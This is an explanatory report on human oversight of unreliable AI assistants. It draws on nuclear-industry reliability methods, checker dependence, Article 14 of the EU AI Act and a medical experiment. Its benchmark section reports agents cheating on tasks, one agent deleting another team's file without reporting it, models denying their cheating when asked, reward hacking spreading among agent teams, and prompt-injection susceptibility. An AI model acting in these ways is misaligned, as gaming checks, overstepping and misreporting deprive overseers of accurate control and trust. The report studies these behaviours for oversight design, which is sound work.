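# Designing Safe Workflows Around an Unreliable AI Assistant

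## Why an AI assistant's errors are hard to plan for

An AI assistant is a program, today usually a large language model, that drafts letters, summarises files, writes code, suggests diagnoses or carries out multi-step computer tasks for a user. Most of its output is right, but nobody can predict how much will be wrong or where the errors will be. An organisation that uses one has to arrange its work so that the errors do little harm. Nuclear engineers and hospital managers faced this problem with other machines long before language models existed.

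### Workflows, checks and escalation rules

A workflow is the order of steps for doing, checking and releasing a piece of work, along with the person or machine that does each step. For example, in an office that answers letters from the public, a model might draft 1,000 replies a day, which clerks read and the mail room sends. Suppose that 3% of the drafts, or 30 a day, contain a serious error, such as a wrong deadline for an appeal or a refund that the office has no power to grant. The assistant's error rate is then 3%, because the error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong in a way that matters for the task, which excludes faults like a clumsy sentence.

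A check is a step meant to find errors before they do harm, such as the clerk reading a draft or a small program comparing every date in it with the office's calendar. A check can let an error through (a miss) or flag something that was correct or harmless (a false alarm). Escalation means passing a case to someone with more time, skill or authority under a stated rule, such as "Any reply that mentions a court date goes to the legal desk the same day." "Ask a colleague if you are unsure" hardly qualifies as such a rule, because it depends on the clerk feeling unsure, and the worst drafts may read well.

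Many organisations describe their safeguard only as "a person reviews it", which is too vague to be a design. Reviewing 1,000 drafts a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, more than four clerks can work in a full day. If the office has assigned one clerk, she has less than half a minute for each draft. The description also omits what the clerk compares the draft with, whether she may reject it, and who would find out if she missed something.

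Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as an organisation deliberately assigning particular people to monitor a system and intervene when something is wrong. These people must be able to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. Giving them responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control. In the paper's example, a tool looks for bleeding on head scans. The radiologist on duty corrects individual outputs, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the system's error rate over time. Each job uses different information, and "a person reviews it" covers at most the first job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly criticise the software industry for telling users to audit and double-check outputs while providing almost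 none of the mechanisms needed to do so.

### Why an error rate does not carry over

Knowing an AI assistant's error rate would help workflow designers decide how much checking to require, but a rate measured in one test applies only under the conditions of that test.

Differences between models are the easiest to see. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark counts how often agents, meaning assistants that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating here means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still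 using, and finished without filing a report. The benchmark has 25 such scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | Faisal |
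| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Faisal |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, among models on sale in the same season. Rates also vary between versions, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate for a single model is also imprecise. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so a manager who plans for 41 bad runs in 1,000 should be ready for anything between 12 and 78. That range assumes that her tasks resemble Gray Swan's, which they probably do not.

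The same models rank differently on another kind of failure, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an incoming letter. Two Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. An office that chose its model for honesty about finished work may not get the one that best resists these attacks.

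The material a model is given can matter as much as the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions and knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat was a weak remedy, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. Drafting letters is a different task, but an office whose model consults an archive of earlier replies has some reason to worry about what those replies contain.

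The wording of instructions also affects an assistant's behaviour, and the effect differs between models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions and audited 1,518 records of what they did. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the average tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But cheating increased in four models, so the average would mislead anyone using one of them.

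The same study shows how much the reported rate of cheating depends on how it is calculated. Earlier audits of Cybench, a well-known set of such puzzles, had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. Part of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. In that study, 41.5% of attempts passed and 26.1% passed honestly, so the same cheated passes made up 15.4% of all attempts and 37.1% of passes. The rest of the gap must come from differences in models, settings and detection methods. The 0.3% figure came from NIST, the US standards agency, which cautions that its figures reflect what its detection tool found and that the tool may have missed cases.

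The number of incidents also depends on how severe an error must be to count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about misbehaving agents, 3,607 so far. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved, so the collection can't be used to calculate an error rate. Within the collection, though, there are about thirty times as many reported incidents as severe ones.

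The office therefore has to get its 3% figure from its own letters. The usual method is an audit sample, in which someone closely examines a random selection of outputs. Even this gives only a rough estimate. If an auditor reads 200 drafts and finds six serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 6%. A new model version or a change in the instructions also makes the estimate out of date.

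### Capable assistants and rare errors

Assistants that make such errors can still be capable. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Few of the people who might have to review such a model's work could do that work themselves.

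Better models can make fewer errors and still be harder to check. Suppose four clerks share the 1,000 drafts. At an error rate of 3%, each clerk sees seven or eight serious errors a day and stays in practice. At 0.1%, each sees one about every four working days, after reading some 1,000 drafts. After long runs of good drafts, readers come to feel that checking is pointless. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents, and they cite studies in which users took fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Their work is a position paper, and part of its evidence on agents is developers' own accounts of boredom and lost attention. The mechanism is still plausible,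 because a language model's mistakes usually appear in the same confident prose as everything else it writes.

Asking the assistant whether it did the job properly is a poor substitute for reading its work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

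### Three research traditions

Psychologists and engineers have studied unreliable machines and their human minders for decades, mostly in separate literatures.

Researchers who work on trust calibration study when people should rely on a machine and when they do. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do on the case at hand. A clerk who trusts the model on opening hours and distrusts it on appeal deadlines may be better calibrated than one who trusts it moderately on everything. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would have helped.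 Misuse often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. Disuse gets less attention in debates about AI, but an office that rewrites every good draft from scratch gets no benefit from the model.

Research on alarm fatigue, mostly from hospital wards and industrial control rooms, finds that people respond more slowly or stop responding after many warnings that needed no action. Their response depends on the alarm's precision, the share of warnings that point to a real problem. When real problems are rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. This matters for any plan to have software mark doubtful drafts for the clerks, because each extra mark makes the others a little easier to ignore.

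Human reliability analysis is an engineering method developed mostly in the nuclear power industry. Analysts break a job into defined tasks and estimate a human error probability for each, which is the chance that a person fails at that task under stated conditions such as time pressure, training and the layout of the controls. They then combine the estimates to find how often the whole sequence fails. Reviewers are given a failure rate like any other component, so an office that uses the method has to estimate how often its reviewer will fail, whereas offices that plan only for "a person reviews it" implicitly assume that the rate is zero.

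### The residual error

The basic arithmetic joins the machine's failure rate to the reviewer's:

residual error = error rate × chance that the check misses, given that there is an error

Residual error is the share of outputs that are still wrong after every check. If the office's model errs in 3% of drafts and the clerks miss one serious error in five, the residual error is 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6%. At 1,000 drafts a day, the office sends out six bad replies daily, or about 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. If the clerks miss half the errors, the office sends out 15 bad replies a day.

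The condition at the end of the formula, which is easy to overlook, means that only a clerk's record on bad drafts matters. A clerk who approves every draft unread makes the right decision 97% of the time but misses every error. The office cannot work out the clerks' record on bad drafts from their corrections alone. If they catch 24 errors a day, there may have been 30 errors, with one in five missed, or 48, with half missed. To find out, the office has to audit replies after the clerks have approved them, or add known errors to the drafts and count how many the clerks catch. Audits of approved replies need to be large. If 0.6% of released replies contain errors, a sample of 200 will contain 1.2 bad replies on average, and about three in ten such samples will contain none.

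The two factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the error rate to 1%, but the clerks now find errors so seldom that they come to miss 60% of them. The residual error is 0.01 × 0.60, which is again six bad replies a day. A manager who assumed the clerks would still miss one in five would have expected two. These numbers are invented, and a better model will often leave the office better off.

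If two clerks fail independently, adding a second who also misses one error in five cuts the misses to one in 25, leaving 1.2 bad replies a day. But two people who read the same smoothly written paragraph may well miss the same errors, which engineers call dependence.

Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce errors of its own, which the formula leaves out. If the clerks spoil 1% of the 970 sound drafts by trying to correct them, they add nearly ten bad replies a day, more than they miss in the first example.

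### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

The EU has begun to regulate this kind of review through Article 14 of its AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. These include certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. An office that sends out routine replies would probably fall outside the high-risk class, unless the letters decide something like a claim to public benefits.

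The article mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically. In the formula, this awareness helps only if it lowers the clerk's chance of missing an error, and Article 14 sets no figure for that chance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) outlines regulators' choice between simple checklists and costly experiments that measure whether the oversight works. The clerk could pass a checklist even with only half a minute to check each draft.

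The law is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state may waive this requirement by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception is wide because police and border agencies are among the most likely users.

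These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Article 14 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

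## Nuclear plants: estimating what a second check is worth

Article 14 sets no figure for how many errors an overseer may miss. Nuclear engineers have worked with such figures since the 1970s, because estimating the risk of a reactor accident requires estimating how often the operators and their checkers will fail. They usually assume that a routine check misses one error in ten. That figure is based on little evidence, and an office with an AI assistant should not copy it. The method they use it in is more useful, especially when a checker tends to fail for the same reasons as whoever did the work.

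### From a written procedure to a probability

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the final version in 1983. A companion guide, Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983), works through an accident in which a reactor loses coolant through a small leak.

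Analysts begin by visiting the plant and questioning operators until they can more or less do the job themselves. They break the job into small actions and list the likely errors in each, such as skipping a step or turning the wrong switch. Then they look up a human error probability for each error. In the leak example, an operator following a long written procedure without tick boxes has a 0.01 chance of skipping any one step. The chance of misreading a value is 0.006 on a chart recorder and 0.001 on a digital display. The chance of picking the wrong switch is 0.003 among similar switches that differ only in their labels, and 0.001 if the controls are grouped by function.

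The analysts combine these numbers in an event tree, a diagram that forks at each action into success on the left and failure on the right. One of Bell and Swain's trees has four forks. The control-room operator may forget to order some tasks outside the control room, and the operator who goes out may forget to check one valve, to open some others or to close off the pump rooms. Each omission has a probability of 0.01 and any one of them counts as failure, so the analyst multiplies along each failing path and adds up the paths:

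0.01 + (0.99 × 0.01) + (0.99² × 0.01) + (0.99³ × 0.01) = 0.039

If each of four steps goes wrong once in a hundred times, the whole job goes wrong about four times in a hundred. Analysts often calculate this total before estimating the chance that somebody notices and corrects an error. If the total is already low enough, they can skip that estimate.

The letters office could draw a similar tree. The model has to read the incoming letter correctly, choose the right rule and work out the deadline. The clerk then has to compare the draft with the file, and the mail room has to send the corrected version. Even without numbers, the tree would show whether anyone checks the deadline.

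### Adjusting for time, stress and training

The tabulated probabilities assume ordinary conditions, so analysts adjust them. A simpler method called SPAR-H makes this step easy to follow. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, give its two starting values: 0.01 for diagnosis, such as deciding whether a pump should run, and 0.001 for action, such as starting it. The analyst rates eight conditions and multiplies the starting value by a number for each. These are some of the multipliers for diagnosis:

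| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Barely adequate time (about two-thirds of the normal time) | 10 |
| Low experience or training | 10 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Highly complex task | 5 |
| Poor written procedures | 5 |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 |
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| High experience or training | 0.5 |

In one of the course's examples, a crew has just enough time to restore a plant's service water, under high stress and in a complex situation. This is an action, and the three multipliers are the same as for diagnosis, so the estimate is 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1.

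Simple multiplication can produce impossible answers. An inexperienced person with barely enough time for a highly complex diagnosis would get 0.01 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 5, and no probability exceeds 1. When three or more conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which N is the starting value and C the product of the multipliers:

error probability = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

This brings the 5 down to 0.83.

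Looking for a mistake in a draft is closer to diagnosis than to action. The clerk needs two minutes for each draft and gets less than half a minute, which is well below what SPAR-H calls "barely adequate" time. An analyst might rate her time as inadequate, and SPAR-H then sets the chance of failure at 1. That is too high, since she will still spot some obvious mistakes.

### How often a checker misses

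Swain and Guttmann's draft has a table for people who check other people's work in nuclear plants:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written material | 0.20 |
| Unusual, one-off check, such as watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check, such as taking one's own measurement | 0.01 |

The ranges around these values are wide, from 0.05 to 0.5 for the first and from 0.10 to 0.9 for the second. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience of weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare (1% or less), when they did nothing but look, and when they had to watch for several kinds of defect at once. A clerk reading AI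 drafts works under the last two of these conditions, and under all three once the model's errors are rare, so she will probably miss more than one error in ten.

The difference between 0.10 and 0.01 comes from what the checker does. A checker who takes a measurement performs about as well as the person who did the original work, because she is repeating part of it. A checker who looks over a colleague's shoulder tends to see what she expects. Swain and Guttmann describe a checker who thinks the operator is reliable and then overlooks an error in plain view.

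They also describe a check at an assembly plant. An inspector was supposed to look up the correct force for tightening a part in his own instructions, then watch the meter on the wrench while the assembler tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the value. The assembler tightened the part while looking back at the inspector, who eventually said it was fine. The check was supposed to catch 90% of errors but caught none, so an analyst who relied on that figure would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

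Many checks fail because nobody really does them. The draft gives a 0.5 chance that a worker uses a checklist improperly, for example by doing several steps and then ticking them all off at once, and some of its reviewers thought even that too optimistic. If a clerk approves one draft in four without reading it and misses 10% of the errors in the rest, she misses 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.10) = 32.5% of all errors, mostly in drafts she never read.

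Extra checkers add less than one might hope. In an experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two found about 15% more each. Inspections after the sixth found almost nothing. Those inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, whereas a second checker in a power plant expects to find nothing and may regard the job as make-work. Swain and Guttmann therefore assume that a second checker misses half of what the first one missed, and they give no credit for a third. In the earlier example, the second clerk would have cut six bad replies a day to 1.2 if she failed independently of the first. Under this rule, she cuts them to three.

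Swain and Guttmann argue that a second check is unlikely to be worth dropping even if, as people sometimes object, workers get careless when they know that somebody will check them. If the checker catches nine errors in ten, the worker would have to make ten times as many errors before the check did net harm.

### The five dependence equations

The assumption that a second checker misses half comes from THERP's treatment of dependence. Let k be the chance that a person fails at a step when the previous failure doesn't affect her. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for her chance of failing after the previous step has failed.

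Suppose the office's clerk would miss 10% of errors if she were independent of the model, so k = 0.10. The model writes 30 seriously wrong drafts a day.

| Dependence | Chance of a miss | With k = 0.10 | Bad replies sent each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 3 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | about 4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | about 7 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 16 or 17 |
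| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30 |

The equations are all versions of one formula:

chance of a miss = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the weight of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. We can read a as the share of cases in which the clerk goes wrong simply because the draft was wrong. In the remaining cases, she has her ordinary chance of a miss.

Under this formula, the miss rate can never fall below a, however good the clerk is. At high dependence, training that cuts k from 10% to 1% reduces the bad replies from 16.5 a day to about 15. Keeping k at 10% and reducing the dependence from high to low cuts them to about four. Most of the effort spent on training would therefore be wasted at high dependence, although training is usually the first remedy an office considers when its reviewers let too much through.

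The 10% in this example is an assumption about a clerk whom the draft does not influence. It should not be taken directly from Swain and Guttmann's table of checkers, because their estimates seem to already allow for some of the checker's trust in the operator. Putting the table's 0.10 into the equations would count part of the dependence twice. Treating a language model as the first person in the sequence is also a leap, since Swain and Guttmann had two human actions in mind when they developed THERP.

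### What raises dependence and how a workflow can lower it

SPAR-H sets the level of dependence according to whether the same people perform both steps, whether the steps are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the second step comes with new cues, meaning information that was not there at the first. According to Kelly and Boring's table, the same crew working in the same place at nearly the same time is completely dependent. If the same crew comes back later to the same place, dependence is high without new cues and moderate with them. A different crew has moderate dependence if it acts soon afterwards and low dependence if it acts later. For chains of checkers, an extra rule sets dependence to at least moderate for the third error in a sequence and at least high for the fourth.

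A clerk who writes a reply with the assistant's help and then approves it herself is therefore close to complete dependence, and her approval would catch almost no errors. A colleague who reads the reply at once would have moderate dependence and miss about seven of the 30 errors. If she read it the next morning instead, she would miss about four.

These levels are too generous for a colleague who sees only the draft. In SPAR-H's table, new cues make no difference when the crews are different, presumably because a second crew in a control room has its own instruments. A clerk has no separate source of information unless the office provides one. If the model has misread the date on a citizen's letter and the clerk reads only the model's summary, she will miss the error no matter when she checks.

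The NRC's newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), fits this case better. Under it, the analyst works out how failure at the first task changes the situation for the second. The analyst checks whether the two tasks share functions or systems, a location, personnel or procedures, and whether they are close in time. The first failure can affect the second task in three ways. It may change the task itself, for instance by using up the time for it. Both tasks may rely on the same information or the same understanding of the situation. Or they may compete for the same staff or equipment. The clerk with the misread summary has the second problem, and a clerk who must also answer the telephone has the third.

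An office can reduce dependence by giving the reviewer information that did not pass through the model. She could read the citizen's letter and write down the deadline before opening the draft. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. It takes longer, so the office might require it only for deadlines and refunds. A small program could also calculate the deadline from the case file. A second language model is a weaker choice if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

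Workers can catch some skipped steps without being vigilant. Swain and Guttmann note that when step 5 of a procedure is physically impossible without step 4, a worker who skips step 4 always discovers the omission. A mail system that blocks a letter until its deadline matches the calendar would work similarly, as long as the calendar is right.

*Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024), by the specialist firm Human Reliability, describes a similar distinction that hospitals make between two kinds of double check. In an independent check, two people verify the information separately. In a primed check, the first person shares details that can bias the second, as the assembler did when he told the inspector the value. Double checks are popular, but the firm cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that double checking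 medication leads to fewer errors or less harm than single checking. That leaves open whether strictly independent checks would do better.

### The weights have little evidence behind them

THERP's weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 look more exact than they are. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the weights never had a documented technical basis. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts used them unchanged for more than forty years.

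Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from experiments in which students operated a simplified nuclear simulator. Professional operators made too few errors on it to be useful. In the scenario they analysed, the students raised a reactor from 2% to 50% power. The researchers counted how often a student failed at one action and how often the same student also failed at a later one. With w failures at the first action and m failures at both, the formula above gives:

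a = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))

For one pair of actions, five students failed the first and one of them also failed the second, so a is about 20%. For another pair, two students failed the first and both also failed the second, so a is 100%. The values of a for the paper's eight pairs range between these two. With these weights and k = 0.10, the office would send out between about eight and all 30 of its bad drafts.

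The samples are tiny, with 12 to 16 trials and only one or two double failures per pair, and one of the 100% estimates comes from a single student. All eight pairs had at least one double failure, and a pair with none would have had an estimate of zero, so these pairs are a poor guide to how often dependence is absent. The choice of k probably also pushes the estimates up. Yang and Park used SPAR-H's value of 0.001, although the students failed the first action in 6% to 33% of trials. If their independent failure rate at the second action was really 10%, the 20% estimate would drop to about 11%.

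Still, most of these values would have to fall a long way to reach THERP's "low" weight of 5%. Yang and Park also found less dependence when the two actions were in different parts of the display, which fits the older advice about location. They call the analysis preliminary. Until better data exist, the five levels are best used to find out how much a design depends on its reviewers being independent. An office that can tolerate seven bad replies a day but not 17 needs to know whether its clerk's dependence is moderate or high, which it can't look up in a table.

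### When a safeguard counts as independent

Refineries and chemical plants deal with the problem by not counting safeguards that might fail together as separate safeguards. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose the control that keeps a tank from overflowing fails once in ten years, an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years. But if the alarm uses the same sensor as the control, and that sensor is what failed, the alarm won't sound, and the true frequency is one overflow in 1,000 years.

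A safeguard counts in this multiplication only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. Under the guidance accompanying the international standard IEC 61511, the layer must be specific (designed to prevent the particular accident), independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers, dependable (reducing risk at least tenfold), and auditable (so that the plant can test whether it works).

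A person's response can qualify, though engineers usually give it no more than that tenfold credit. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, requires that the operator can reliably see a clear signal, has enough time to act, is capable of the action, and is not busy with other tasks. Plants normally add a written instruction and regular training.

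The clerk in the letters office would fail most of these tests. Nothing signals which drafts are wrong, she has less than half a minute to check each one, and her only evidence comes from the model she is checking. Under the refinery's rules she would get no credit, and the office would have to plan as if all 30 bad drafts went out. She might get some credit if she had the case file, a written list of things to compare, two minutes for each draft and a regular test with planted errors. She would still have to show that she catches nine errors in ten to get credit for a tenfold reduction in errors.

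### A sum that assumes independence

The same question comes up in arguments about whether AI systems are safe enough to use. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticises a test of whether AI models can spot hazards in scientific laboratories. The models were judged unsafe to deploy because none got more than 70% right. Radpour objects that a model working alongside a person need not be that good, since an accident requires both to miss the hazard. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the model misses 30%, Radpour calculates that both will miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. The model therefore appears to reduce the share of hazards missed by 14 percentage points.

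The general point is right, since a mediocre second checker can be worth having. The 6%, however, holds only under zero dependence. THERP's equations give the following joint miss rates, depending on who looks first:

| Dependence | Person looks first, then the model | Model looks first, then the person |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Low | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| High | 13.0% | 18.0% |
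| Complete | 20.0% | 30.0% |

At low dependence, Radpour's argument holds almost entirely. At high dependence, the benefit shrinks from 14 points to seven if the person checks first, and to two if the model does. In the bottom right corner, the person accepts the model's verdict and misses 30% of hazards, more than the 20% she would have missed alone. The order matters because if she searches the room first, the model's failure to flag a hazard can't make her search less carefully.

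Even when the person and the model work separately, their misses may not be independent, because some hazards are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the hazards are easy, and the person misses 5% of these and the model 10%. The other half are hard, with miss rates of 35% and 50%. The averages are still 20% and 30%, but both miss 0.5% of the easy hazards and 17.5% of the hard ones, which makes 9% overall. That is 1.5 times the 6% in the paper.

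Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, notes that the gain depends on people acting on the model's warnings, and asks for benchmarks that measure how much human and AI errors overlap. But Radpour then asserts that the errors of an AI adviser or auditor remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, because a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a fair reason to expect some difference between their errors, but it doesn't show that the person keeps looking as carefully once the model is there. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a good result, but the reduction of about 45% is well short of the 70% that the paper's calculation assumes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and models differ.

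### Which parts carry over to AI

An office can use the structure of these methods unchanged. It can list the steps, ask how each could fail, write down what the reviewer checks the draft against, and calculate what happens if she is less independent than hoped.

The tabulated probabilities are less suited to checking AI drafts. Bell and Swain restrict most of them to normal operating conditions and to licensed, qualified staff with at least six months in their jobs. Most concern people following rules, and Bell and Swain say there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision. Reading AI drafts requires constant interpretation and decisions. The model's own error rate is even less suitable for a handbook because it can change with every update.

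A course by Idaho National Laboratory shows what goes wrong when analysts borrow error probabilities from the wrong kind of task. THERP's error probability for a routine, repetitive operation is 0.003 to 0.01. At that rate, a concert pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in the first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes, and that is far too many for a professional.

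The office can measure dependence with Yang and Park's formula. It would collect, say, 100 letters for which the model got the deadline wrong, and ask clerks to work out the deadline for half of them without seeing the draft. The other half would go through the normal review, mixed in with correct drafts. If the clerks get 10% wrong alone and let 40% through in review, then a = (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 33%. With only 50 letters in each group this is a rough estimate, but it is based on the office's own clerks and model. By this estimate, nine of the 12 bad replies now going out each day are due to the clerks seeing the draft first.

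## Physicians supervising a model that gets worse

Medical researchers have run the kind of comparison suggested for the letters office, between people who judge a case alone and people who have seen the AI's answer. In one experiment, the AI also got worse during the session without warning, as an office's model might after an update. Few participants noticed. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help them, although it should reduce dependence on the AI.

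### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify each of 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, and 11 were experienced doctors.

An AI system gave a verdict on each recording, and the researchers told participants that it had reached 96% accuracy in validation. The researchers had edited the verdicts by hand so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

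Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. This second procedure, called cognitive forcing, also let the researchers measure how well these participants did without help.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided answers showed no significant decline, so the recordings had not become harder. Participants did worse because they adopted the AI's wrong verdicts. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 reported the decline.

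Participants also lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. On five-point scales, confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. Confidence had clearly fallen by the third block, but trust not until the fourth. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unaided answers also fell, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own judgement when they should have doubted the AI.

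The experiment has several limits, most of which its authors point out. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice might have affected the results, though tiredness should have lowered the unaided scores as well. The AI failed quickly and eventually completely, whereas a real failure might come and go or affect only some patients. The last block combined wrong verdicts with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. Participants did a single task, with no patient to examine and no other test results. More information might have helped them catch the AI's mistakes, but a real ward would also have added time pressure and interruptions.

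### Why committing first did not help

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos recommended cognitive forcing to reduce overreliance on AI. A person who sees the machine's answer first may start from it and look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she has to answer first, she must examine the case herself, and she then considers the machine's answer as one more piece of evidence.

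In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the group that answered first scored 52% and the group that saw the AI first scored 65%. Guessing would give 50%, since there were only two possible answers. The gap is little more than one recording per person, and its 95% confidence interval, based on the spread of the scores, is roughly −2 to 27 points. Cognitive forcing may therefore have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much in this block.

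THERP's formula gives a rough estimate of the dependence. If participants working alone would have judged 80% of the recordings correctly, their independent chance of an error was k = 0.20. The weight of dependence a is then about 0.35 for the group that answered first and 0.19 for the other, both between THERP's "moderate" and "high" levels. The 80% is an assumption, and at 70% the weights would be about 0.26 and 0.08.

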